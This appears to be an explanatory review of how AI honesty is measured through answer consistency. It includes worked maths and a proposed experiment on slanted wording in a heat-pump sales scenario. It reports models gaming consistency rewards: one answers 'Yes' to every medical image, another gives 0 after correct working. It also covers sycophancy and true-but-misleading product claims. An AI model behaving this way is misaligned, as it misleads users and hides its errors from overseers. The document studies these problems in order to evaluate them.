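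C3 came first on every benchmark, but its lead over repeated answers was sometimes small and didn't hold for every model. On the statistics questions, for instance, C3 did worse than repeated answers for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Besides adding sentences, C3 measures the distance between two sets of answers, while the methods based on repeated answers and paraphrases measure agreement within one set. Applying C3's distance to paraphrases would show how much of its advantage comes from the added sentences.

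A model that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, both with and without the added sentence, has a distance of zero and therefore a perfect C3 score, even though its answers often contradict each other. Using C3 as evidence of a settled belief also requires checking how much the original answers vary.

All four methods aim to predict whether an answer is correct, so they can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. They can also miss mistakes. Wu and colleagues warn that "a model can be consistent and still wrong", and found that models tended to give stable wrong answers to some questions, including a sizeable group of statistics questions.

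### What happens when developers train for consistency

Developers can reward a model for giving matching answers, which is attractive because it doesn't require an answer key. The danger is that the model will make its errors uniform. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions many times each. On 60 of them it gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, and on the other 40 it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time. Its accuracy is:

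0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%

If training makes the model always give whichever answer was more common, it will be right every time on the 60 questions and wrong every time on the 40. Its accuracy will rise to 60 percent, so the training will seem to have worked. But its answers to each of the 40 questions will always agree. Before training, two answers to one of them disagreed 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which could have warned a user that something was wrong.

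*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues mathematically that this happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. As training continues, the probability of the most common answer approaches 1, whether or not it is true.

Rewarding consistency can improve accuracy when a system's most common answer is usually right. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers trained a system that looks up documents before answering, and rewarded it only for giving similar answers to paraphrases of a question. The share of trivia answers that exactly matched the expected answer rose from 42.0 to 51.5 percent. The researchers think this happened because correct answers survive rewording better than invented ones. They acknowledge that some answers became consistently wrong, but argue that this is better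 than being wrong unpredictably. That may be true for a user who asks once, but a user who checks an answer by asking again loses the inconsistency that was their only warning of an error.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that training for consistency can produce uniform errors. The model it studies answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. After one round of training on paraphrase consistency alone, the model answered "Yes" to every question, regardless of the image. Its answers to paraphrases matched perfectly, but its accuracy fell from 84 percent to about 50. When the researchers also penalised wrong answers, the model became more consistent and could still tell positive cases from negative ones.

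Models have learned similar shortcuts when rewarded for agreement among their repeated answers to a single wording of a question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to give 0 as its final answer to different science problems. In one, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0. If the working shows what the model believed, the training made its answers less honest as well as less accurate.

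*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that accuracy on new problems collapsed at about the time the reward for agreement jumped. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose without a matching gain in accuracy. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers had not settled when training without correct labels works as of October 2026.

Even training that uses correct answers doesn't always improve both accuracy and consistency. Choi's training, which made Llama 3.1 8B more consistent but less accurate at mathematics, raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 6 percentage points but lowered its consistency score by 0.11.

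Consistency training is more closely linked to honesty when the prompts differ in what the user wants to hear. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same way with and without irrelevant cues, such as leading questions. The model became less likely to adopt users' beliefs. But *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites an experiment in which such training made models more sycophantic. A model that agrees with every user is consistent in always agreeing, so the training has to specify that the answer itself should stay the same, and preferably also that it should be right.

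### True claims in the most believable wording

A model can give the same true answer every time and still mislead people through its choice of words. Suppose an assistant works for a company that sells the Aro, a heat pump whose main rival is the Bela. However customers phrase their questions, the assistant tells them: "The Aro heats more rooms than the Bela. The Bela uses less electricity than the Aro."

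Both sentences are true, and the assistant never contradicts itself. But it describes the Aro's advantage with "more" and the Bela's with "less", and people tend to find "more" statements easier to believe. Customers may therefore overrate the Aro. The assistant need not intend this, since training on customers' ratings or sales could produce the same habit.

MASK wouldn't detect the problem, because Ren and colleagues deliberately limited it to explicit falsehoods. A test of accuracy wouldn't detect it either, because the heat pump assistant's information is accurate. Ren and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude models described honesty evaluations as this kind of test, checking whether a model was "providing accurate and factual information". Developers revise their published rules, so anyone holding a model to its developer's standard needs to check whether the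 current version covers misleading emphasis and wording as well as false statements.

Researchers could look for this habit by combining a paraphrase test with human ratings:

1. Choose true comparisons, half in favour of the Aro and half in favour of the Bela, and write a "more" and a "less" version of each.
2. Tell the model that it works for the Aro's seller, ask about each comparison in several wordings, and record both the claim it makes and the version it uses.
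3. Ask again without mentioning the seller, to find out what the model holds to be true.
4. Have people rate the accuracy of both versions, with each person seeing only one version of each claim and some false claims mixed in.
5. For each claim, subtract the average rating of the version the model didn't use from the average rating of the version it did use.

The result of the last step is the advantage that the model's wording gave the claim. The slant is the difference between the two groups of claims:

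slant = (average advantage for the Aro's claims) − (average advantage for the Bela's claims)

Suppose raters score every "more" version 8 points higher than its "less" version. Three models that make identical claims could then get these results:

| How the model words its claims | Advantage for the Aro's claims | Advantage for the Bela's claims | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "more" | +8 | +8 | 0 |
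| "More" for the Aro, "less" for the Bela | +8 | −8 | 16 |
| "More" or "less" at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models have perfect paraphrase consistency, and none of their answers is a lie. The model that always uses "more" makes its claims easier to believe, but it does this for both products. Only the model with a slant of 16 gives one product's claims an advantage over the other's.

The slant could have an innocent cause. People shopping for a heat pump want to save electricity, so "uses less electricity" may be the natural way to describe the Bela. To check, researchers could repeat the test after telling the model that it works for the Bela's seller. If it now uses "more" for the Bela's advantages and "less" for the Aro's, its wording depends on whom it works for. If its wording stays the same, the slant probably comes from the way people usually talk about heat pumps.
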